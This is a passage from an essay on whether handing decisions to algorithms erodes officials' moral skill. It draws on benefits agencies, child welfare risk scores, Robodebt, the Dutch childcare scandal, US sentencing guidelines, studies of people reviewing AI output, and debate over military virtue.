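For each file, officers would write down which facts mattered, what the claimant ought to get, and what they decided. Two raters would score the answers without knowing which office they came from. The main measure would be the share of exceptional cases in which the officer found the crucial fact and thought the rule should not apply, minus the share of lookalikes wrongly treated as exceptions. An officer who made an exception for everybody would score zero. By a rough calculation, 150 experienced officers in each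 group would give a good chance of detecting a fall of ten percentage points, if about a tenth of the variation in scores lies between offices, as it did between classes in Qi's trial. Newcomers would need larger groups because they have no earlier score.

Ideally, officers would agree at the start to take part but not know when the test files were coming, since people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* did something similar, giving 120 students a surprise knowledge test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT.

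After the second test, the software would stay off for two more months, and the experienced officers would then take a third test to show whether any loss had persisted. Because the decisions would affect real claimants, the researchers should also have independent staff check a sample of actual refusals from both groups of offices throughout the year.

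## Officials, and whether automation removes the practice

No agency seems to have run a trial like that, but governments have been handing decisions to computers since the 1960s. Their experience bears on premise 3 of the deskilling argument, that delegation removes the practice. An official who loses authority over a case may still read the whole file, while one who keeps it may never look. The effect on moral skill depends on how much of the noticing and judging the official still does.

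### From the front desk to the software

Bovens and Zouridis describe how this work disappeared from Dutch student grants. Officials in the grants department once knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw one student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

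When computers arrived in the mid-1960s, they only stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step required standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Later the students entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the successive stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion belongs to the people who design the software and translate the law into it.

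Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce or drop the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. The new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when a road sign was missing. Legislators removed officials' authority at the same time as the work was automated, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

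The designers exercise real discretion when they decide how to define vague terms, and an administrative court once rejected the way they had programmed the rules on students' travel expenses. But this gives them little practice at recognising exceptional cases, because they settle how to treat everyone of a certain type and don't read anyone's letters. Bovens and Zouridis compare their work to drafting rules. In Aristotle's terms, the designers do the legislator's job, and someone else still has to supply the equity.

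Designers do not always hold the power either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, studied an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. They found that the ministry made many of the important choices. Some criteria, such as willingness to move for work, did not appear in the legislation.

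In both Dutch agencies, an official looked at an individual case only if the person objected. Only a few specialists therefore still got practice in judging cases, and the cases they saw came from people confident enough to complain. Even that work has started to change, as a Dutch court has tried out an AI system that helps paralegals prepare traffic-fine appeals for the judge. Paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision 67% of the time without the system and 48% of the time with it.

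Putri and Syahrina report that result in their review, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, and take it as a sign that staff do not surrender to the system's suggestions. The lower score suggests that the system misled or distracted staff, but it does not show how they would perform after the system was gone.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed laws, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. They also think the change did some good, since a computer's decision can't be influenced by whether someone arrived by car. Premise 3 looks right for these large agencies.

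### Child welfare workers and the risk score

The situation is different when a machine advises people who still make the decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams decided which of 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Some randomly chosen teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. A child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal, while one with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance.

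The workers had little use for scores in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a very high or low score matched what they already thought, they said so and went on to the next report. When it didn't, they usually said the score was wrong because it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular factors such as alcohol, and left out the context. One team declined to investigate a report of neglect with a score of 19, partly because the boy was given soap, even if only small pieces, and had made it home from school.

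Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and no statistical relationship between scores and decisions overall. This is good evidence that the workers kept judging for themselves. They probably did so partly because the teams had to discuss each report before they looked at the score, which preserved the practice almost completely. The study also began soon after the tool arrived, before anyone could have lost much skill, and the workers knew researchers were recording them.

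Workers can be independent of the tool and still judge badly, though. These workers had only a vague idea of how it worked. One explained a low score by saying that the only thing on record was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. People who can always find a reason why the score is wrong will not learn from it when it is right.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, social workers also disagreed with a similar tool's scores about a third of the time, according to research reported by the Associated Press.

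Newcomers may be less independent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior colleagues who had decided cases before the tool existed. This could be an early sign that newcomers are failing to develop their own judgment, but it would also be sensible for beginners to follow the score if it were better than their own guesses. The senior workers were far more likely to send reports for investigation, even among cases with similar scores, and the study doesn't show whether those extra investigations protected children or disturbed families unnecessarily.

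### What caseworkers do before they decide

Much of the skill in making a decision may lie in the work that comes before it. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) draws on extended observation of caseworkers in the front-line offices of Nav, Norway's welfare agency, as they assessed what help people needed. The caseworkers searched for clues across several sources and made many small judgments about what each clue meant. They often recorded none of this reasoning in the file.

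The fieldwork shows the practice that automation could remove, but not what automation actually does, because the offices were not using AI for these assessments. An agency that looks only at recorded decisions could conclude that software makes the same ones, and then remove a good deal of that practice without knowing it existed.

*Menneske og maskin* ("Human and Machine"; Andresen and Nygaard, 2026), from a later part of the same project, reports on four focus groups in which Nav advisers tried a research prototype that summarised a person's records, flagged warning signs and pointed out missing information. The advisers liked it and thought it could save time and stop them overlooking things, provided they could see its sources and overrule it. They described professional judgment as something they had built up through experience and wanted to keep.

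These wishes partly conflict. The advisers hoped to hand over the gathering of information and keep the judgment, but in the earlier fieldwork, caseworkers were making judgments as they gathered it. A caseworker who has read ten years of records notices things she would not think to ask for in a summary. However, the same project found that assessments varied a lot between caseworkers, and a rushed adviser with no summary may read very little. The advisers also worried that managers would turn any time saved into bigger caseloads, leaving them with the summary but without the extra hour with the client.

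Digital tools can also create new needs for judgment. Kvakic and Larsson (2024), in *Caseworkers on the digital streets*, interviewed 26 Norwegian child welfare workers in focus groups and found that technology had increased their need for discretion. For example, they now had to decide how available to be to families and whether they could use private information they found online. Caseworkers in Lipsky's day seldom faced these moral questions. But the technology was mostly phones and social media, which don't make decisions for caseworkers, so the study shows little about the effects of delegating decisions to machines.

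### The cases that machines leave behind

Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found that automation's effect on discretion varied by type of agency. Discretion shrank most in employment services, where officials were already sorting people into standard categories. Officials at Sweden's employment service felt they had become operators of the system, but Portuguese job counsellors kept most of their discretion, apparently because their tool was immature and relied on old data. In welfare and public health, people stayed involved but increasingly handled only unusual cases.

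The review shows this variety better than it explains it. Thirteen of the 21 studies concern welfare and public health. The finding that police discretion survives rests on one study of Dutch national security advisers, and the finding about courts rests on the study of traffic-fine paralegals. Putri and Syahrina also searched only one database, for open-access articles in English.

Their finding about welfare suggests a good objection to premise 3. If software settles the routine claims and sends the exceptional ones to a caseworker, the caseworker may get more practice with them than before. Someone who used to see one exceptional claim a week among fifty routine ones could now see five a day.

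Whether this happens depends on which cases the software sends. Many of the "edge cases" in the review are claims with missing data or conflicting records, which need not raise any moral question. The man with £14,000 from his insurers would not be among them. His form is complete and his balance is over the limit, so a program with no instructions about kitchen fires would not flag his case. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in language models that tracked families' progress using case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could pick out signs of progress, but they missed the cases that took a social worker's training to recognise, which were the ones where staff would have wanted help. The agency could run these models, which included Llama 3.1, on its own computers, and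 the best current systems might do considerably better.

Even if the software did find every exceptional case, the caseworker would practise judging these cases but no longer noticing them, because each would arrive already marked as unusual. She would also see few ordinary claims, and so lose her sense of what they look like. Premise 3 can therefore be true of noticing even where it is false of judging, and noticing is the part of moral skill that practice seems most likely to improve.

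Officials can also keep some discretion by manipulating the information they enter into an algorithm. Putri and Syahrina describe American caseworkers who did this to get higher payments for foster carers. This takes skill, and perhaps moral skill if the carers needed the money. But the caseworkers' reasons stay hidden from supervisors and colleagues, so nobody can correct a caseworker who does it for the wrong families.

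### What stops staff from overruling a machine

Polish job centre staff could change the group that the algorithm chose for an unemployed person, but they did so in fewer than 4% of cases. This low rate does not by itself show deference or lost skill, because working conditions may also affect how staff oversee the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines, and has neglected their working conditions. Her study of the same algorithm identifies four groups of influences on oversight: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

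Of these, professionalism is most closely connected to skill. But Polish staff may often have left the algorithm's choice alone because changing it seemed pointless. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that in 2011, before the algorithm, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got any help from an employment programme.

Scarcity of this sort affects how often officials make exceptions. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can depart from the standard recommendation only a limited number of times. She should do so when the benefit in the present case exceeds the value of saving the exception for later. With two cases and one exception left, for example, she should use it on the first only if the gain exceeds the expected gain from keeping it for the second. If she expects a few cases in which an exception would do enormous good, she should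 forgo exceptions in many cases where they would do less.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit the model loosely. Caseworkers directed more of their exceptions to a type of housing when people had recently left it and freed places. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing could explain that. Pokharel and colleagues had to infer the standard recommendation from past decisions, so an "exception" here means only an unusual decision. Still, the model shows why a low rate of overrides is poor evidence of deskilling, since a caseworker may notice ten deserving cases and have room for one.

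### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The computer spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with years-old payslips, the government demanded money back. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

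Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for records. The scheme removed most of that work, as premise 3 predicts. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that people had seen what was wrong. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned her superiors about false debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department continued the scheme without appealing against his decisions.

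The evidence from Robodebt is mostly of officials who saw the wrong and either could not stop it or chose not to. Staff who dealt with the public had no power to end the scheme, and some of the senior officials who had that power ignored or withheld the warnings. Many others may have noticed nothing, but an inquiry hears mainly from people who spoke up or were in charge.

Robodebt is also an odd example of moral deskilling because its victims did not need an exception to the rules. Under the law, benefits already depended on fortnightly income, so an official who applied it as written would have cancelled the debts. The department lacked a way for people who had spotted the error to get it corrected. This resembles institutional deskilling, but we could call it a loss only if we knew that the department had once handled such warnings better.

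### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is closer to the subject, because the rule itself caused harm. The Netherlands pays a large part of parents' childcare costs and expects them to pay the rest. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not show they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own share could have to repay all of it. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many of them after officials wrongly treated them as fraudsters.

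A computer model helped choose which applications officials should check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. But people adopted and enforced the all-or-nothing rule, so the scandal is weaker evidence about automation than its reputation suggests.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed the tax authority, the politicians who had made an unforgiving law, and the administrative courts that had upheld it. The law had no hardship clause to let officials soften the result. Again, someone inside had seen the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice.

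The courts' change of position makes it harder to argue that everyone else saw the wrong and was powerless. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned its earlier rulings and held that the tax authority could take account of what parents had actually paid, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law. On this later reading, officials and judges had spent years enforcing a rule more harshly than the law required. A second parliamentary inquiry titled its 2024 report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law").

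"Could not act" still seems the fairer description of a junior official, because until 2019 the highest court kept confirming that officials had no discretion. The judges are harder to excuse. District judges who later reviewed their own courts' part in the affair acknowledged that they had followed the strict line for too long. They had full files, parents in the courtroom and constant practice at deciding cases, and they could examine the evidence directly rather than through a machine, so lack of practice can't explain any failure to see the injustice. Any judges who saw it and deferred to a higher court behaved much like an official who defers to a computer.

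### American judges after the binding guidelines

A change in American sentencing law offers a cleaner test of whether following rules erodes judgment, because it did not involve computers. From 1987, guidelines required federal judges to choose sentences from a grid, which set a range of prison terms for each combination of offence seriousness and criminal record. The longest term in a range could generally exceed the shortest by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever was greater, and judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

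A judge appointed in 1995 had spent ten years sentencing under binding guidelines when they stopped being compulsory, while one appointed in 2006 had never sentenced anyone while they were binding. If binding guidelines weaken judgment, the earlier appointee should now stay closer to them than the later one.

In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. She found that judges appointed after *Booker*, the ruling that made the sentencing guidelines advisory, appeared less anchored to them than judges who had worked under the binding system. Differences between judges had also doubled since the ruling.

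Evidence from the federal court in Boston counts against lost skill as an explanation for the gap between older and newer judges. Ryan Scott found in *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) that some judges there went below the guidelines about as often as they had before the Booker ruling, while others did so three or four times as often. The second group could evidently still depart from the guidelines after years of being bound by them.

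A judge can depart from the guidelines often without recognising exceptional cases, for example by taking a year off every sentence. Yang found that female judges and those appointed by Democratic presidents used their new freedom more, which suggests that some departures reflected the judge's outlook more than the facts of the case. In a later paper, *Free at Last?* (2015), she found that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants widened after *Booker*. To measure skill, researchers would have to check whether a judge's departures went to the defendants who most deserved them, and people disagree about who those are.

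Habit is at least as good an explanation. Judges still have to calculate the guideline range before they choose a sentence, and a judge who has treated that range as the answer for ten years may find it hard to treat it as a suggestion. If earlier and later appointees chose equally discerning sentences when they could not see the range, that would suggest habit rather than lost skill.

Or the older judges may agree with the guidelines. When the US Sentencing Commission surveyed federal judges in 2010, about three-quarters preferred the advisory system and very few wanted the binding one back, which suggests that many saw some value in guidelines they were free to ignore. But their agreement doesn't prove that their judgment has survived. Judges who impose five years for a certain crime hundreds of times may come to feel that the crime deserves five years, much as the volunteers in the invented-disease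 experiment went on making the AI's mistakes.

The two groups of judges also differ in other ways, such as age. Party politics is a less likely explanation than it might seem, because George W. Bush appointed the new judges in the first four years after *Booker*, and it was Democratic appointees who tended to use the extra discretion. Many of the new judges had also worked with the binding guidelines as prosecutors or defence lawyers, so the guidelines had some influence on them too.

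Even the binding guidelines left judges with a lot of practice. They still read a report on each defendant's life, listened to the defendant and decided disputed facts. The main thing they gave up was weighing those facts to reach a sentence. Even if judges lost little skill this way, a benefits officer might lose more after software stopped sending her the files.

Comparing judges appointed before 1987 with those appointed in the 1990s could help show whether people fail to acquire judgment under binding rules. The earlier judges had learned to sentence without guidelines before working under binding ones, while the later judges had known only the binding system. If the earlier judges used their discretion better after 2005, when the guidelines stopped being binding, that would suggest that people keep a skill once they have formed it and that the greater danger is to those who never form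 it. The comparison is difficult because the earlier judges were much older by then and fewer of them were left.

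## Whether reviewing a machine's decisions keeps the skill alive

Premise 4 of the deskilling argument is that reviewing decisions is no substitute for practice in making them. Federal judges still heard every case themselves under the binding guidelines, but an official who reviews a machine's decisions may see little more than its answer and a button to approve it.

### Vallor's supervisor argument

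Vallor defends the premise by asking how anyone would become fit to supervise her imagined cyber-defence system. She argues that a person must be an expert at making decisions of the same or a similar kind to deserve the authority to overrule one. People become experts by making such decisions repeatedly, learning from their successes and mistakes, and taking correction from those who are already good at it. Once the system makes the decisions, nobody in the profession makes them regularly, so new supervisors have nowhere to learn, and eventually no experts are left to correct them.

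This is mainly an argument about newcomers. The first supervisors will have made the decisions themselves before the system arrived, and the argument doesn't show that reviewing would make them worse at it. To show that, Vallor relies on how little reviewers get to do. She thinks people who supervise armed robots may have less discretion than air traffic controllers, because each of them could be watching dozens or hundreds of machines with a fraction of a second to object. They would then be unlike the elite military judges, chosen for their wisdom, that one might hope for. But not all reviewing has to be this rushed. A benefits officer who checks refusals could have twenty minutes for each if her employer were willing to pay for it.

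### Whether a reviewer must first have done the work

Regulators tend to agree that reviewers need expertise. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists it among the things an operator should have. It is less clear that reviewers must gain this expertise by making the decisions themselves. Arrigo Sacchi coached AC Milan to two European Cups without having played professional football. Maxwell Perkins edited Hemingway and Fitzgerald but never published a novel. Elena Kagan had never been a judge when she joined the US Supreme Court, which mostly reviews other judges' decisions.

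Coaches, editors and appeal judges are somewhat unusual reviewers, since many of them did the work before they reviewed it. They also had better conditions for learning than most people who check a machine. A coach soon sees whether his advice worked. An appeal judge hears a lawyer explain what the first judge got wrong, then discusses the case with colleagues and gives written reasons. A lawyer for the man with £14,000 would have pointed to the letter about his burnt kitchen, but the officer has to find it herself. Hearing appeals may therefore be good practice at judging a problem that someone has raised, but it gives less practice at noticing one.

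Evidence from technical work is mixed. The customer-support workers who learned from an AI assistant were reviewers of a sort, because they decided whether to send each suggested reply. But in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks and stop to ask the user's permission along the way. They cite research on how heavy use of automation affects skill and critical thinking, and reports from programmers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to check.

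Their paper reports no experiment of its own, and evidence that AI users lose skills doesn't show whether reviewing slows the loss or causes it. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who make decisions themselves, people who review a machine's decisions and people who do neither. No published study seems to have done this for moral judgment. The trial of benefits offices proposed earlier could make this comparison if it added a third group, where officers review the software's decisions.

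### An invented example

Vallor claims that nobody gets practice in moral judgment once a machine makes the decisions. Whether that is true depends on which cases the machine leaves to people. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose an officer decides 2,000 claims a year and 1% of them are exceptional, so she sees 20 of those. A machine then takes over 90% of the claims and leaves her 200. It might select those 200 at random, or it might recognise exceptional claims well enough to pass on 80% of them. The agency might also give one reviewer all the claims the machine passes on from the caseloads of ten former officers.

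| Arrangement | Files one person reads in a year | Exceptional cases among them | Exceptional cases nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 0 |
| Machine passes on 10% at random | 200 | 2 (1%) | 18 |
| Machine passes on 10%, including most exceptional cases | 200 | 16 (8%) | 4 |
| One reviewer for ten caseloads, random choice | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 180 |
| One reviewer for ten caseloads, most exceptional cases included | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 40 |

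Delegating decisions to a machine can concentrate practice in one person as well as reduce it. With a good machine, a single reviewer still sees 160 of the 200 exceptional cases in the ten caseloads, so total practice falls by only a fifth. But the other nine officers get none of it. The reviewer sees eight times as many exceptional cases as any officer used to, and could become better at them than any of the ten had been, provided she finds out when she is wrong. When she leaves, though, the agency has nobody with recent practice to replace her.

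The result also depends heavily on how well the machine recognises exceptional cases. Some machines do this well. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied the breast scans of 461,818 women in Germany. An AI system classed 57% of the scans as normal, and those contained only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that doctors found. If the doctors had read only the other scans, about 1 in 70 would have shown a cancer, compared with 1 in 160 overall. The AI may have been less accurate than this suggests, because nobody could count the cancers that both the AI and the doctors missed.

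A developer can check a cancer detector against biopsies, but no comparable test shows whether a claimant deserved an exception. In the example, a machine that referred only 10% of the exceptional cases to reviewers would do no better than random selection. A real machine could do worse if it mostly picked out incomplete or inconsistent forms.

### Losing touch with ordinary cases

Seeing only the difficult cases may weaken a reviewer's judgment. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposal to let AI report normal chest X-rays with no human involved, which UK rules currently forbid. It suggests that radiologists who saw only abnormal X-rays might gradually change their idea of what is normal. Trainees would also have less chance to learn to call an X-ray normal with confidence, which some radiologists consider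 harder than spotting disease. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that people in any kind of work who handle only edge cases will lack the routine experience they need to judge them. Both papers predict this effect without measuring it.

In the invented example, 184 of the 200 files that a good machine refers to the reviewer are not exceptional, so the reviewer still sees plenty of claims where the rule should stand. But these claims are not typical, because something in each one made the machine's result uncertain. A newcomer who learned the job from these files might think that half of all claimants have insurance payouts or muddled records.

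Some evidence suggests that the mix of cases people see affects their moral judgments. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether scientific proposals were ethical. When unethical proposals became rare, people began to count more of the ambiguous ones as unethical. The cases a machine sends a reviewer could similarly shift her idea of what makes a case exceptional. This wouldn't necessarily be a loss of skill, since her new standard might be better.

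### Looking for something rare

An agency might also ask a reviewer to check the claims the machine has already settled. With the good machine in the example, these include 4 exceptional cases among 1,800 claims, or one in 450. People are bad at finding things this rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

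Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The combined estimate of this shift is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention, which was also associated with poor performance among Casner's airline pilots.

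A reviewer who approves a machine's bad refusals may still have all her skill. But if she isn't paying attention when she approves its decisions, she gets very little practice, and her skill may fade over time.

Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every answer whether they were right made them even readier to say that nothing was there, probably because nearly all the feedback confirms this answer when targets are rare. This complicates Vallor's view that feedback is essential to expertise. Similarly, an officer who applied the rule to all 2,000 claims and got perfect feedback on each would learn 1,980 times that she had been right, and might reasonably stop looking for exceptions. The experiments involved searching for things like letters, weapons and tumours, and nobody has shown that officials respond to moral feedback in this way. If they do, they need to hear mostly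 about the exceptions they missed, and frequent feedback on ordinary cases could do harm.

### Checking in a hurry

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

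The advice reduced the experts' average error. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of a 25% threshold switched to the wrong side after bad advice. In 29 others, good advice corrected a mistake. Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. Some of the switches may not have been caused by the AI's advice, since people often give slightly different estimates on different days, and the study had no second round without advice for comparison.

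More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. This is consistent with Vallor's claim that reviewers need their own expertise, although ignoring advice that usually helps can be unwise.

Reviewers can miss many errors even when checking is their whole task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed messages to patients that an AI had drafted. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. They were about as bad at noticing omissions as false statements, so an officer working from a summary of a file may not notice that it leaves out a crucial letter.

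People may not correct a machine's mistakes even when they are sent the cases in which it has the least confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped them on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had answered wrongly.

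People don't always know that they have stopped checking. Some of those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, realised only later that their attention had slipped. When short of time, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it, but they looked harder when more was at stake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many requests for approval will start approving them by rule of thumb, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

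### Deciding before seeing the answer

Reviewing is closest to deciding when reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's, as the child welfare teams in Colorado did. The German breast-screening system worked this way for the scans its AI rated most suspicious. Doctors read and judged these scans first, and the machine then reviewed their work. If they had found nothing, an alert prompted them to look again. Doctors saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result.

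When the same system classed a scan as normal, it showed doctors that label before they read the scan. Doctors spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no label. Among the scans that the AI classed as normal, doctors found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 when at least one of the two doctors was using the AI, and in 2.3 per 10,000 when neither was. The label may have made them less careful. But the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the doctors chose when to use the AI, so the two sets of scans may have differed.

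*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of American child protection workers, reports that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions more efficient and fairer. That is a good reason to keep reviewers, but it doesn't show that reviewing maintains their judgment.

Premise 4 is probably false for reviewers who read the whole file and make up their own minds first, because they still practise almost everything a decision-maker does. It is much more plausible for people who approve answers that are nearly always right. Unfortunately, agencies automate largely to save time, and an officer who decides all 2,000 claims herself before looking at the computer's answer doesn't save any.

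## Soldiers, and whether ordinary moral life supplies the skill

A benefits officer who spends her day approving a computer's refusals still gets moral practice at home, but according to premise 5 of the deskilling argument, this does not make up for what she has lost at work. Philosophers have debated the premise mainly for soldiers, whose work is very far from ordinary life. If ordinary life can teach soldiers when not to kill, it can probably teach benefits officers when not to refuse a claim. Even if the premise is true for soldiers, it could be false for benefits officers, because their decisions are closer to everyday ones.

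### Learning virtue in war

Vallor regards military virtue as a kind of contract between soldiers and their society. Soldiers agree to fight as decent people would, and society keeps treating them as members of its moral community. She contrasts the parades that greeted American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that met veterans of Vietnam, whose service the public could no longer see as virtuous. In *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?*, Hasselberger (2024) similarly worries that people will stop seeing the army as a civic institution as AI takes over more military work.

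In Vallor's view, courage and compassion require very different things in battle from what they require in civilian life. She accepts that soldiers often have to decide in an instant, but thinks it takes a remarkable amount of moral knowledge to keep a military operation from descending into chaos. Not every officer has this knowledge, but if nobody in the chain of command has it, she argues, catastrophe becomes much more likely, however good the rules of engagement are.

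In 2013 Vallor thought it "highly questionable" that simulations could have the moral gravity that produces real virtue. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) goes further. In a passage that Hovd quotes, she writes that soldiers cannot acquire military virtues "in the classroom, or even in a simulator", but only in war, where situations are unstable and success and failure have lifelong moral consequences. Without that experience, she argues, soldiers may be inspired by words like "courage" and "discipline" but won't learn from them how to act.

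If she is right, automating the use of force removes the only place where these virtues can form. An army might try to cultivate them in its software engineers instead, but Vallor asks what practice would teach the engineers, who are even further from the fighting. She cites a plan for unmanned aircraft in which the US Air Force expected to need relatively few mission directors and to move much of the skill from the field to technology development offices. The Air Force wrote that leaders would need different skills, but did not mention moral ones.

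Vallor supports her claim about simulators with a theory of how people learn virtue, not with an experiment. Nobody dies when a trainee makes a mistake in a simulator, and this may well limit what the trainee learns, but it doesn't follow that the trainee learns nothing. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* takes the more moderate view that AI in military education helps when it gives students more morally demanding practice and harms when it replaces that practice.

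Experience of war also does not reliably teach restraint. When the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006, those who had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those who had seen little. They may have had more opportunities to do it, and the survey depended on what they were willing to admit. Vallor could also fairly reply that practice builds virtue only when learners have good examples to follow and people to correct them, but this would mean that soldiers' restraint owes more to those people and less to the experience of war.

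### Hovd's reply

Hovd believes that military courage is ordinary courage in a particular setting. He thinks Vallor's argument depends on military virtue being a separate kind of virtue, so that courage in war has nothing in common with courage anywhere else. On his view, even a moderately virtuous recruit arrives with most of what they need to tell right from wrong in war, though they must still learn some practical skills and how to read an unfamiliar situation. Keeping soldiers away from the battlefield would therefore not leave them unable to recognise a wrong.

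One of his objections to separate military virtues is that, in a democracy, elected civilians control the armed forces and need some standard by which to judge them. If people could learn to judge conduct in war only by experiencing war, the US Congress would be unfit to oversee the military, just as Vallor thinks inexperienced supervisors are unfit to oversee armed robots.

His other objection is that most soldiers see too little combat to form habits of virtue from it. Hovd doubts that combat and the time they spend reflecting on their duties in training could together create virtues from nothing. The training has to build on moral skills that recruits already have.

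These are good objections to the idea that military virtue is wholly separate, but Vallor doesn't need to claim that. A careful driver has most of what it takes to drive a lorry safely, but still needs practice in one. Military virtue could similarly build on ordinary virtue and require practice of its own. Civilians could then judge the military with help from people who know war, much as courts judge surgeons with help from expert witnesses. This view also fits Vallor's 2013 paper better, since she values military virtue partly for keeping soldiers and civilians in the same moral community.

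The objection that combat is rare is harder for her to answer. If most soldiers never learn virtue in war, they can't lose much to automation. She could reply that the few who do learn it there teach the rest, so losing those few would do great harm. This is plausible, but it means most soldiers learn virtue from other people's experience, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that only war can teach it.

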